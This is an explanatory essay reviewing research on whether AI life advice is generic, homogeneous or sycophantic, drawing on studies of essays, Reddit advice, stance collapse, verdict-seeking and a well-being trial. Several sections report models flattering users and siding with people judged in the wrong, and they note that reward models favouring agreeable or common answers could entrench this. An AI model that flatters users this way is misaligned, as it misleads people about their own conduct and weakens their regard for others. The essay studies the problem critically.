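
In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping the hygiene that prevents disease but no longer pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers did too. Others wrote that standards of hygiene differ between cultures, or that religious purification is a search for the sacred.

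The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Editors invited the human writers and likely picked people who would disagree. The researchers also reduced each model's essays on a question to one representative argument before comparing the models, which excluded any rarer arguments. The 3.4 percent therefore shows that different models' typical answers are alike, but not how much a single model's answers vary.

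### What prompts for diversity recover

Kim and colleagues also asked each model for a set of essays at once, telling it to vary the claims, reasons and structure as widely as possible. The share of main arguments that were unique within a model's set ranged from 45 percent for GPT to 82 percent for Gemini.

However, the new arguments often differed from the ones people had made. Each model recovered only 50 to 55 percent of the distinct human arguments in the *New York Times* debates. All five together recovered 73.9 percent. They found 98.1 percent of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8 percent of those that one person had made. Depending on the model, 40 to 52 percent of the varied arguments matched nothing a human writer had said. The study measured difference, not quality, so some of these may be good ideas that the few invited writers missed.

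The models' supporting reasons were also more alike than people's. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0 percent of people's reasons were unique, compared with 9.1 percent of the models' reasons when the models were given only the question and 22.9 percent when they had to vary their answers. This part of the study covered only 16 debates, but it is the most relevant to the complaint about generic advice. On cybersecurity, for example, one person recommended complex passwords and frequent software updates, while a model wrote that security failures create "significant externalities". The models' reasons were also more hedged.

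Automatic evaluators may reinforce the pattern. The researchers tested six, including reward models trained on people's preferences. When one human essay made a common argument and another made a unique one, the evaluators favoured the common argument in 59 to 75 percent of debates, although the lowest result could be due to chance. Common arguments may sometimes be better, but training a model on these scores would push it further towards common arguments.

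### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence that models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which covers a wider range of requests. The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended questions that people had typed into chatbots and chose 100 for testing. They report results for 25 models, each of which answered those questions 50 times. A separate program turned each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content got similar lists. The researchers then scored the similarity of each pair of lists, from near 0 for unrelated lists to 1 for identical ones.

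When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The same company made both models, so this match is less surprising than one between models from different companies.

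For comparison, randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different questions. Jiang and colleagues describe this figure as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. For a fairer comparison, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses answers to the same question that express different ideas. One answer might compare time to a river and another to a thief. Such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, simply because they shared a topic, length and style.

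Between 20 and 32 percent of these different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61 percent of answer pairs in the original study, even though that study used settings meant to increase variety. The original answers therefore still show some convergence, but a score above 0.8 doesn't prove that two answers say the same thing.

Reading the answers for their ideas gives a clearer picture. Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 models write 750 metaphors about time, and a river appeared in 80.5 percent of them. People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so the models could be using the comparison as often as people do. Neither study has a human comparison group. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

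They also tested five rewordings of the request, one of which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The poet prompt spread the embeddings out more than any other. Among the answers that a model judge could classify, it also reduced the share with the most common idea. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance. A persona may therefore spread the embeddings out much more without adding many new ideas.

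### The same text for a different reader

Most of these measures use only the text, so they can't detect anything that depends on the world or the reader. If the third answer's figure for the night bonus were wrong, correcting it would leave the idea density at 0.38, because any figure counts as one word and no ideas. The main argument would also stay the same, and a judge looking for empty rhetoric would have no reason to change its label.

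Novelty is just as hard to detect, because every measure gives a text the same score whether or not the reader already knew what it says. A reader may already know what a surprising sentence says, or learn something from a stock phrase.

Advice also isn't useful just because it is different. If the nurse says she has been falling asleep at the wheel, ten advisers who all tell her to stop driving home after night shifts will score badly for variety, even though she should listen to them. To find out whether a reply is true, new and useful to her, an evaluator would have to look at her payslip, ask what she already knew and follow what happened after she decided.

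## Blind comparisons of AI advice with human advice

People who compare AI and human advice without knowing which is which usually prefer the AI's. In one comparison, raters also found the AI's replies better tailored to the person asking. If assistants gave shallower advice than people do, raters should have preferred the human advice.

### Advice columns and Reddit threads

*ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's answers with columnists' answers to 50 questions from ten well-known columns, including Dear Abby and Miss Manners. The researchers put each question to GPT-4 in June 2023 without telling it to be empathetic. Each of 404 people then read one question with both answers and chose which was more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and which was better overall. On each of these five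 measures, most people chose ChatGPT's answer.

ChatGPT's answers averaged 281 words, and the columnists' averaged 142. Howe and colleagues therefore repeated the survey with 401 people and a word limit that brought ChatGPT's average down to 143. They got the same result, so length doesn't explain the preference. But columnists also write to interest readers who didn't send the question, which may make their answers less balanced and complete.

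Participants could not reliably tell which answer came from a computer. In the first survey, 54 percent guessed correctly, and in the second, 49 percent did. But 77 percent in the first and 85 percent in the second said they would want a human to answer a question of their own. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), licensed clinicians rated GPT-4's advice at least as highly as the advice from experts in a Swedish newspaper column, but gave higher ratings to answers they believed an expert had written. *Me vs. the machine?* (2025) similarly reports that people rated ChatGPT's advice above human advice only when they didn't know ChatGPT had written it.

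Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, used newer models and human replies that many readers had already approved. They took 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit community on self-discipline with more than two million members. For each post, they collected the highest-voted reply and another at the 90th percentile of votes in its thread. GPT-4o and GPT-5, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time, each wrote a reply too.

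The 161 raters worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, human resources, counselling and personal training. Each rater read two posts and rated the four replies to each post from 1 to 7 on six statements. Two of the statements bear directly on shallowness: that the reply was "likely to be effective" and that it was "tailored to the recipient's unique situation or needs". The two models' replies scored higher on average on both statements than either kind of human reply.

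GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, the tendency to please people at the expense of objective guidance, where GPT-5 did slightly better. A model that is better at mathematics and reasoning is therefore not necessarily a better adviser, although raters ranked the two models' replies equally overall. They ranked both well above the human replies. The models' lead grew when raters imagined the person following the advice for several months, so immediate appeal can't fully explain it.

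Raters recognised the models' replies as AI-written far more often than they mistook human replies for AI, but they still preferred the models' replies. GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the threads, but its replies also beat the top-voted ones in a comparison on 20 newer posts, with three of the researchers as raters.

Part of the models' advantage may come from presentation. In a second study, 49 raters compared edited versions of GPT-4o's replies and of top-voted human replies. Human replies that a model had edited without outside suggestions ranked best overall, but the editing had nearly tripled their average length, from 113 words to 317. Human replies ranked last when the model followed the earlier raters' suggestions and kept them to about 120 words. It is therefore hard to tell whether raters were responding to the quality of the advice or its length.

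### What a single rater can't see

Suppose 50 people write that they keep putting things off, and an assistant tells each of them to start with five minutes a day, of thesis writing for one and guitar for another. Someone who reads all 50 replies will notice that only the activity changes, but someone who reads just two may find both well tailored. Kumar and colleagues' raters read two replies from each source, which is too few to reveal this kind of repetition. *Argument Collapse* could detect it in essays because it compared each argument with many others.

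The raters also judged the advice right after reading it. A plan to get up at five every morning may look effective on the page, but people may give it up within days. Finding out whether advice works requires studies that follow people afterwards, such as the well-being trial in the next section.

The raters also hadn't asked for the advice themselves. They couldn't check the facts of someone else's life, and they may have given credit for suggesting a five-minute rule that the person had already tried.

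All of this also applies to the Reddit replies, so it doesn't explain why the models won. Both kinds of advice may have been generic, and the models' advice may have been clearer and kinder. The comparisons do suggest that, by these raters' standards, someone who would otherwise ask strangers online loses little by asking a model.

### One stance for nearly everyone

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, by Kumar and three co-authors, compares human and AI replies to 1,280 Reddit posts to see what an adviser does across many situations. The posts came from 13 communities and covered subjects from personal finance to domestic violence. The human reply was the top-rated comment, and GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the others.

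A model judge scored each reply on whether it comforted or challenged the person, and on whether it helped them see their situation clearly and make their own choice. The scores sort the replies into five stances. A reassuring reply might tell the nurse that her exhaustion makes sense and ask what would make her willing to stay. A challenging one might point out that she has twice nodded off at the wheel and is still discussing her pay. A practical one might list what to ask the clinic before Friday.

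The other two stances are enabling and cynical. The enabling stance is a failed attempt at comfort, which means telling her that whatever she feels like doing must be right. The cynical stance is a failed attempt at challenge, which means telling her that every employer will wear her out, so it makes no difference where she works.

The table gives the percentage of replies in each stance, as judged by GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model.

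| Stance | People | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 46.2 | 99.8 | 95.5 | 91.3 |
| Challenging | 7.6 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| Practical | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Enabling | 20.2 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Cynical | 20.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Effective number | 3.87 | 1.01 | 1.24 | 1.45 |

The last row is the effective number of stances, the exponential of the entropy. If p is the share of replies that take a given stance, then

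N = exp(sum of p × ln(1/p) over all five stances)

Take an adviser who reassures half the time, challenges a quarter of the time and gives practical help in the remaining quarter. The entropy is

1/2 × ln 2 + 1/4 × ln 4 + 1/4 × ln 4 ≈ 1.04

and exp(1.04) is about 2.83. The adviser uses three stances but scores a little under 3, because one of them is more common than the others. Using all three equally would give exactly 3, and reassuring everyone would give 1. GPT-5.1's score of 1.01 therefore means that it took the same stance almost every time.

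People adjusted their replies to the subject much more than the models did. In replies about domestic violence, 26 percent of human responses took a stance other than reassurance, compared with 93 percent in replies to people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong. The highest figure for any model on any subject was 26 percent, from Gemini.

Much of the variety in the human replies was bad advice, however, since 41 percent of them were enabling or cynical. If we leave out those two stances and rescale the rest, the effective number of stances falls to about 1.95 for people and to between 1.00 and 1.19 for the models. The models still vary less, but the gap is much smaller than when all stances are counted.

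The choice of judge also affects the scores. GPT-5.4-nano agreed with one researcher's scores 73 percent of the time on comfort but only 47 percent on clarity and choice. Two other judges, Gemma and Qwen models, classified 55 to 92 percent of AI replies as reassuring, compared with about 14 percent of human replies. Their scores gave effective numbers of 1.42 to 3.10 for the AI replies, still below the 4.37 and 4.65 for human replies.

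A reply can count as reassuring without being shallow. The category includes even replies with a neutral tone if they connect the advice to the person's circumstances, so it could cover the answer that worked out the nurse's night bonus. Under the judge's instructions, which contain a warning against "lofty platitudes", a hollow promise that everything will be fine counts as enabling. But a vaguely relevant platitude can get a low positive score, which is enough to count as reassuring.

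### Where the reassurance comes from

The researchers also tested OLMo 3 on 1,652 situations after each stage of its training. The table shows the percentage of replies that each judge classified as reassuring.

| Stage | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.9 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| After imitation | 70.2 | 27.0 | 24.8 |
| After preference training | 78.2 | 43.0 | 46.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
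| Human replies | 42.3 | 27.1 | 29.0 |

All three judges recorded a large rise during imitation training, before raters' preferences were used. Preference training then added 8 to 22 points, depending on the judge. The base model needed a different prompt format, which may account for some of the first rise.

The judges' scores differed on whether the range of stances narrowed. The effective number of stances fell from 3.73 to 2.33 over the four stages by GPT-5.4-nano's scores, but rose slightly by the other two judges' scores, because those judges had classed most of the base model's replies as enabling. The evidence that training made OLMo more reassuring is therefore better than the evidence that it narrowed OLMo's range of stances.

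Asking the finished model again seldom produces a different stance. The researchers estimated that six attempts would include at least one constructively challenging reply in only 7.9 percent of the situations where the human reply had been challenging or cynical. Where the human reply had been reassuring or enabling, six attempts almost always included a reassuring one.

OLMo's internal numbers nevertheless held information about which stance would fit. A simple classifier using these numbers from before the reply began identified 75 percent of the situations that called for a challenge, while OLMo's replies challenged constructively in 5 percent of them. A classifier using only the numbers for the input words did nearly as well across all the stances, so much of this information may reflect the topic.

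### Copying people's advice

The researchers tried to restore the missing stances by training the finished OLMo 3 assistant on human replies, using 6,610 situations from Reddit and other advice sites. The effective number of stances rose from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, depending on the version, compared with 4.08 for the human replies.

The retrained models gave worse advice, though. When the human reply had offered a constructive challenge, 57 to 68 percent of the models' replies were cynical. When the human reply had been reassuring, 27 to 31 percent were enabling, up from 12.5 percent before retraining.

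In a blind test, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked replies from the retrained models and the original assistant. They placed each retrained model above the original in about a quarter of their rankings, whether they were predicting what the asker would want now or what would help in the longer term. On seven-point scales, the retrained models scored about 1.5 points lower than the original for truthfulness about risks and responsibilities, and 1.1 to 1.2 points higher for perceived harm. The researchers had registered the opposite prediction before the study.

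One likely reason is that the models learned the faults of the human replies along with their variety. GPT-5.4-nano classified 26 percent of the human replies in the test set as cynical and 14 percent as enabling. Reddit users may upvote harsh replies because they are entertaining. But human advice also differs from a model's in wording, content and format, and the experiment can't show which of these the raters disliked. The results do suggest that an AI can outperform a top-voted Reddit reply more easily than it could outperform a good human adviser.

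### Learning the stance without the wording

The most successful fix taught the model to take the stances people took but express them in its own words. For each training situation, OLMo wrote six replies, three of them with guidance drawn from the human reply. The researchers kept the one whose stance was closest to the human's and trained OLMo to imitate it. They then used reinforcement learning, with Gemma scoring new replies for quality without seeing the human reply.

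Based on the model judges' scores, the repaired model pushed back in 51 percent of the situations where a challenge was central to good advice, almost as often as the models that had copied people. It pushed back in about 6 percent of the situations where no challenge was needed, roughly half as often as those models.

A new group of 159 experienced advice-givers was less impressed. When they predicted what the asker would want now, they ranked the repaired model above the original 49.5 percent of the time, which is about even. For longer-term help, they ranked it higher 56.3 percent of the time. They also rated its advice 0.21 points more harmful on a seven-point scale, although the model judges had predicted it would be less harmful.

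A reply that points out people's own part in a problem may look riskier than one that comforts them, or the raters may have noticed real dangers that the model judges missed. These raters, like those in the earlier studies, were judging other people's problems, and nobody found out what happened to those people.

### Advice that takes the asker's side

Reassuring advice is especially risky when the person asking is in the wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often models take the user's side and how this affects the user. The 11 models they tested, including GPT-4o, affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time on 2,000 posts where a Reddit community had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

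The models seldom told users outright that they were right. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes a user who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model answered that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a wish to understand the relationship. The sentence sounds thoughtful but leaves out the girlfriend's view.

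Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people talked with a model for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had told this model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the reverse, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng and colleagues, 2025).

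The table shows how the approving replies changed people's average ratings, compared with the disapproving ones.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or neutral tone | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

Repairing the relationship included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. Of the people who had received approval, 50 percent apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person, compared with 75 percent of those who had received disapproval. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

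People nevertheless rated the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the approving AI more and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. They found both kinds of AI equally objective. Neither a warmer tone nor being told that an AI had written the reply changed how they judged the dispute. They did, however, rate the same text higher when they thought a person had written it.

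The raters in the live chats were the people who had asked for advice, which removes one weakness of the earlier comparisons. They still preferred replies that left them less inclined to consider their own part in the conflict. Training a model on such ratings would reward it for agreeing with people.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the gap came from approval and how much from disapproval. In the live chats, the disapproving model condemned people whatever they described. Nobody had established who was at fault, so some of them may have been right to stand their ground. The experiments also measured only people's intentions, straight after reading or chatting, and people who intend to apologise may not do it.

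According to Stanford University, telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. The criticism may not be useful, since the OLMo models that copied human replies also became more critical, and raters thought their advice was worse.

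## What happens after people take the advice

Blind ratings can't show whether advice helped the person who asked for it. Few studies have followed up with people after they received advice, although many millions now ask a model about their own lives.

### How many people ask

About 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, according to an internal OpenAI document that the *New York Times* described on 29 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, reports that an OpenAI employee gave the newspaper the document and that OpenAI has not published the figure. Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) repeats the figure and adds that nearly half of these conversations concern relationships. The coverage relies on this one count, and outsiders can't check what OpenAI classed as life advice.

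Estimates of how often people ask language models for advice depend heavily on what counts as advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives. These made up about 38,000 of 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026, or 6 percent. ForkLog's *The Overstated Popularity of AI Emotional Support* reports that an earlier Anthropic count of people seeking emotional support or personal advice came to 2.9 percent. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI data in which 28.1 percent of requests were for "practical advice", a category that could also include household questions such as how to unblock a sink.

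The topics differ too. Relationships accounted for only 12 percent of the requests for guidance in Anthropic's sample, behind health at 27 percent and careers at 26 percent. In the same sample, 22 percent of people mentioned that they had also turned to family, professionals or other sources. Some told Claude that they couldn't get or afford a professional, so without a model they may get no advice at all.

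OpenAI and Anthropic have both found faults in the advice their assistants give. Faisal reports that OpenAI staff warned that ChatGPT could heighten a user's emotions, analyse a situation before learning enough about it, and give definite answers to questions such as "Will he love me again?" Anthropic also accepts that overly categorical advice can inflame a dispute, according to Guyot (2026) in *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*. Anthropic used a model to look for sycophancy and found it in 9 percent of guidance conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

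### Asking for a verdict

A person can ask a model to settle a question or to help her settle it herself. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) call the first "oracle" use and distinguish four tasks in which people choose between the two. The table shows how the nurse might word each kind of request.

| Task | Asking for a verdict | Asking for help |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding someone | "Does my manager want me to leave?" | "What else could she have meant?" |
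| Judging | "Am I letting the ward down?" | "How might my colleagues see it?" |
| Choosing | "Should I take the clinic job?" | "What are my options besides the clinic?" |
| Writing | "Write a text telling my friend I'm leaving." | "Here is my text. Make it warmer." |

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort real prompts into these eight kinds, plus a ninth for everything else. On a test sample, its labels matched one human annotator's 72 percent of the time and another's 74 percent. The researchers used it to label about 60,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, and about 8,500 prompts from 2026. In both collections, people asked for a verdict in more than 90 percent of requests about understanding or judging, but in just under half of requests about choosing what to do.

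The evidence is mixed on whether people increasingly want verdicts. In the older collection, the share of personal questions that asked for a verdict didn't change significantly. People did ask the model more often to interpret a person or a situation, and less often to set out options.

The second source covers a longer period. Fifty-two users of ChatGPT or Claude ran their chat histories through the researchers' program and shared the resulting labels for 140,834 messages going back to December 2022. For a given user, the odds of asking for a verdict in a personal question rose by about 40 percent a year. At that rate, someone who asked for a verdict in half of her personal questions one year would do so in about 58 percent the next.

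Requests for verdicts, however, stayed flat as a share of everything these people typed, partly because they less often asked the model to write personal messages for them. But they sent about twice as many messages each year, so the number of verdicts they asked for more than doubled.

The donors misjudged how they used the model. Before seeing the analysis, they ranked the kinds of request they made most often, and only 12 of the 52 put their most common kind first. Asking the model to decide for them was the most common kind in their data, but they ranked it third, behind asking for different perspectives on a judgement, which they ranked second even though it was the second rarest. Some of the mismatch may arise because donors understood the categories differently, although 92 percent agreed that the report on their own use was accurate.

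Nineteen donors said they intended to ask for fewer verdicts. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" The researchers didn't check whether any of them did. The donors were an unusual group, because the researchers accepted only regular users who brought personal matters to a model, and most who qualified never completed the study.

### What makes people ask for verdicts

Sycophantic and hostile models both seem to encourage requests for verdicts. *LLMs as Oracles* reanalysed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked regularly with a model that affirmed them, one that contradicted them, or a balanced one that did neither. Verdict requests made up 5.4 percent of messages to the affirming model, 5.5 percent to the contradicting one and 4.4 percent to the balanced one. The gap didn't widen over the trial. Flattery can't be the whole explanation, since the contradicting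 model also received more requests than the balanced one. People may ask for more verdicts when a model is already taking sides.

People's beliefs about their adviser may also matter. In a separate experiment, 520 people discussed an upcoming decision with a partner the researchers described as either an AI or another participant. People asked for a verdict in 20.0 percent of messages to the "AI" and 11.1 percent of messages to the "human". Both partners were models, but the researchers had told the "human" one to act like a person, so its replies may have caused some of the difference.

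### What an oracle leaves to the asker

People consulted oracles long before they had chatbots, and the answers were often ambiguous. Cheng and colleagues argue that the benefit came from putting the question into words and noticing one's own reaction to the answer. If the nurse tosses a coin and is disappointed when it comes up for the clinic, she has learned that she wants to stay, even though the toss gave her no information about nursing.

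On this account, a confident and specific reply can do harm by leaving the asker nothing to interpret, so she may stop thinking about the question before she has worked out what she values. This complicates the case against generic advice, because a detailed reply that fits her circumstances may be easier to follow without thinking than a vague one. The researchers present this as a risk and didn't measure whether it happens.

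Vague advice helps only with the part of a decision that depends on what the person wants. The nurse can't work out by reflection alone how much her night bonus is worth or whether she is safe to drive home. If a clear recommendation disappoints her, that reaction can also show her what she wants, as a coin toss can, provided she doesn't mistake the model's confident tone for knowledge and ignore her disappointment.

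A reply can also be specific without deciding for the nurse. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, Cheng and colleagues count facts about PhD programmes as help and "do one" as a verdict, even when evidence supports it. By that definition, the answer that worked out the nurse's pay contained both help and a verdict. An assistant could give her the pay calculations and the suggestion about a day post, then leave the choice to her.

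Models can learn to hold back in this way, but ordinary ratings may discourage it. The researchers trained four small open models to give fewer verdicts and showed 198 people pairs of replies from before and after this training. People preferred the less directive reply 46 percent of the time. They chose it 53 percent of the time when asked which reply would better help them "develop their own interpretation", a result that could be due to chance. A reward model also tended to give lower scores to the models that had cut verdicts most, so further training on such scores would probably bring the verdicts back.

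### A trial that followed people up

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran the most direct test of how advice affects people. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people who broadly matched the UK population. Each person chose health, careers or relationships, answered questions about that subject, and then talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

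The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. In eight of them, people talked with GPT-4o about their own problem. These groups differed in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions called for concrete steps or general advice, and whether the model had access to the person's background and questionnaire answers. The ninth group, the control, talked with the same model about a hobby or interest.

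Two to three weeks later, about 95 percent of participants came back. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the advice. The figure was 77.7 percent when the model had seen their personal information and 73.6 percent when it hadn't. Neither of the other two instructions made a clear difference. People followed high-stakes advice, such as changing jobs or ending a relationship, about as often as low-stakes advice, such as taking a walk. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62 percent said they had done what the model suggested.

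Participants reported this themselves, and some may have misremembered or tried to please the researchers. GPT-4o also made suggestions to the control group, which chatted about hobbies, and 59.5 percent of that group said they had followed its advice. Much of the 75.6 percent may therefore reflect people's general willingness to try, or to say they tried, whatever a chatbot suggests.

Following the advice didn't make people measurably happier than the hobby group. The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group, relative to their starting scores. The paper describes this as a temporary drop in well-being, but it also reports that talking about hobbies briefly raised well-being, which would account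 for at least part of the gap.

By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 points, indistinguishable from zero. People whose model had seen their personal information scored 0.05 points higher than those whose model hadn't, but no higher than the control group. In each group, between 6 and 8 percent of people had meaningfully worse anxiety or depression, with no sign that the advice had raised the rate. However, a filter had blocked replies that looked harmful, a protection ordinary users don't have.

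People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it. The same was true in the hobby group, where the gap was if anything larger. People who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better. Luettgau and colleagues therefore don't treat the improvement as an effect of the advice.

### Why well-being didn't rise

One possible reason is that the advice was shallow. People were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests that novelty affects what they act on, although the researchers didn't vary how surprising the advice was. Telling GPT-4o to give concrete steps didn't make people more likely to follow its advice, and it didn't improve their well-being. This is weak evidence against specific advice, though, because the instruction didn't change the conversations much. It only slightly raised the share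 of messages that contained any advice.

The trial didn't measure the substance of the replies. No group received advice from a friend or a professional, so 20 minutes with a good human adviser might have had the same result.

A simpler explanation is that the conversation was short. People couldn't come back the next day to tell GPT-4o how a talk with a manager had gone, or get another suggestion when the first one failed. Three weeks is also a short time for a career or a marriage to improve. If the nurse asked for a day post and her manager agreed to one starting in April, her sleep scores in February would be no better.

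The measure may also have missed real benefits. A broad well-being score is suited to measuring whether people's lives are better overall, but a person can solve one problem without the score changing much. Good advice can even lower the score for a while, for example by persuading someone to apologise or to see a doctor about a symptom. The researchers also asked people whether the advice had made them feel better, but not whether the problem had gone away. The hobby group's answers were again much the same.

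It may also be that advice seldom solves the problems people brought. A worried parent or a lonely widower may know what to do but lack the money, time or company to do it. This would explain why a chat about hobbies did as well as advice, and it would apply to human advice too.

The trial can't separate these explanations, but the short conversation and the broad measure would be enough to produce its result even if the advice was good. The trial is evidence against the idea that one talk with a model makes people happier in the long run than a pleasant chat would. Researchers could test whether shallowness was the cause by randomly giving people either generic or substantive advice on the same problem, then checking months later whether the problem had been solved.

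### Advice from people who learned from a model

People also pass on what a model tells them. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Participants learned about a topic from either a model's summary or a web search, then wrote advice about it. Those who had used the model felt less invested in their advice, which was also sparser and less original.

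infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,501 evaluators rated advice that people wrote after using a model as less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. The evaluators did not know what caused the difference.

These results are about what people write, so they don't conflict with raters preferring models' own replies in blind comparisons. If the nurse's colleague reads a model's summary about leaving night work and then advises the nurse from memory, she gets only what the colleague took in.

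Melumad and Yun attribute the effect to how models present information. Someone searching the web has to choose sources, compare them and combine what they find, while someone reading a summary gets that work already done. Missing facts can't fully explain the difference, since the result held when both groups received identical facts, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. It also held when ChatGPT supplied web links with its summary.

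The early experiments asked people to imagine advising a friend. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* reports that later experiments found the same effect with topics that mattered to the participants personally. But participants' pay didn't depend on how good their advice was. A colleague who knew that the nurse would act on her advice by Friday might read the summary more carefully or open the links.

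## How well models argue and judge in philosophy

Philosophers state their reasons so that other philosophers can challenge them, which makes philosophy a stricter test of substance than life advice. A model might be able to write in a philosopher's voice, recognise a good argument, or produce one. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a model could imitate Socrates convincingly without being able to refute anyone's argument.

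### Sounding like Daniel Dennett

The best-known test of whether a model can imitate a philosopher's voice used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) trained it further on the works of Dennett, who popularised the word "deepity". They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without picking out the best. They then asked 425 people to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

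Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked his answer over the model's 51 percent of the time. The researchers had expected 80 percent, and guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. Readers of philosophy blogs were right 48 percent of the time, and ordinary research participants did little better than guessing. On two questions, one about robots and one about free will, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

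The participants judged who had written each answer, not whether it was right. Dennett thought most of the model's answers were pretty good, but a few were nonsense or got his views wrong. A wrong claim in his vocabulary could still pass as his. The answers were also too short to need a long chain of reasoning, and nobody could ask a follow-up question. A current model might fool more of the experts, but that would still only show how well it imitates Dennett's voice.

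### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

A model's philosophical judgement is hard to score because nobody can look up the answer to a question such as whether people have free will. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls such questions "conceptual", meaning that they have no accessible true answer and no agreed method for finding one, but that people can make progress on them by debating arguments.

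The researchers therefore rated arguments rather than conclusions. Utilitarianism, for example, holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Someone undecided about it can still see that an objection about infinite amounts of well-being doesn't apply to a version that covers only finite cases.

The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 texts that each defend a position on a subject such as ethics, decision theory, politics or AI safety. Most of the positions came from books, magazines, blogs and online forums. Models wrote 478 of the critiques. Cooper rated 946 critiques, and five other people rated between 25 and 211 each. Rating a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes.

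The raters scored each of seven qualities from 0 to 1, and their instructions penalise generic text. A complaint that a position ignores "nuanced complexities" counts as dead weight if it doesn't name any. A point that would apply to almost any position earns little or nothing for strength.

### A "devastating" critique

One position in the dataset concerns the gap between "is" and "ought". Many philosophers hold that facts about how things are can't by themselves establish how anyone ought to act. The position's author claims to bridge the gap with this argument, given here in slightly different words:

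1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the argument doesn't start from pure facts, because its first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 gave this critique an overall score of 0.9 and called it a "focused, devastating critique". Three human raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05.

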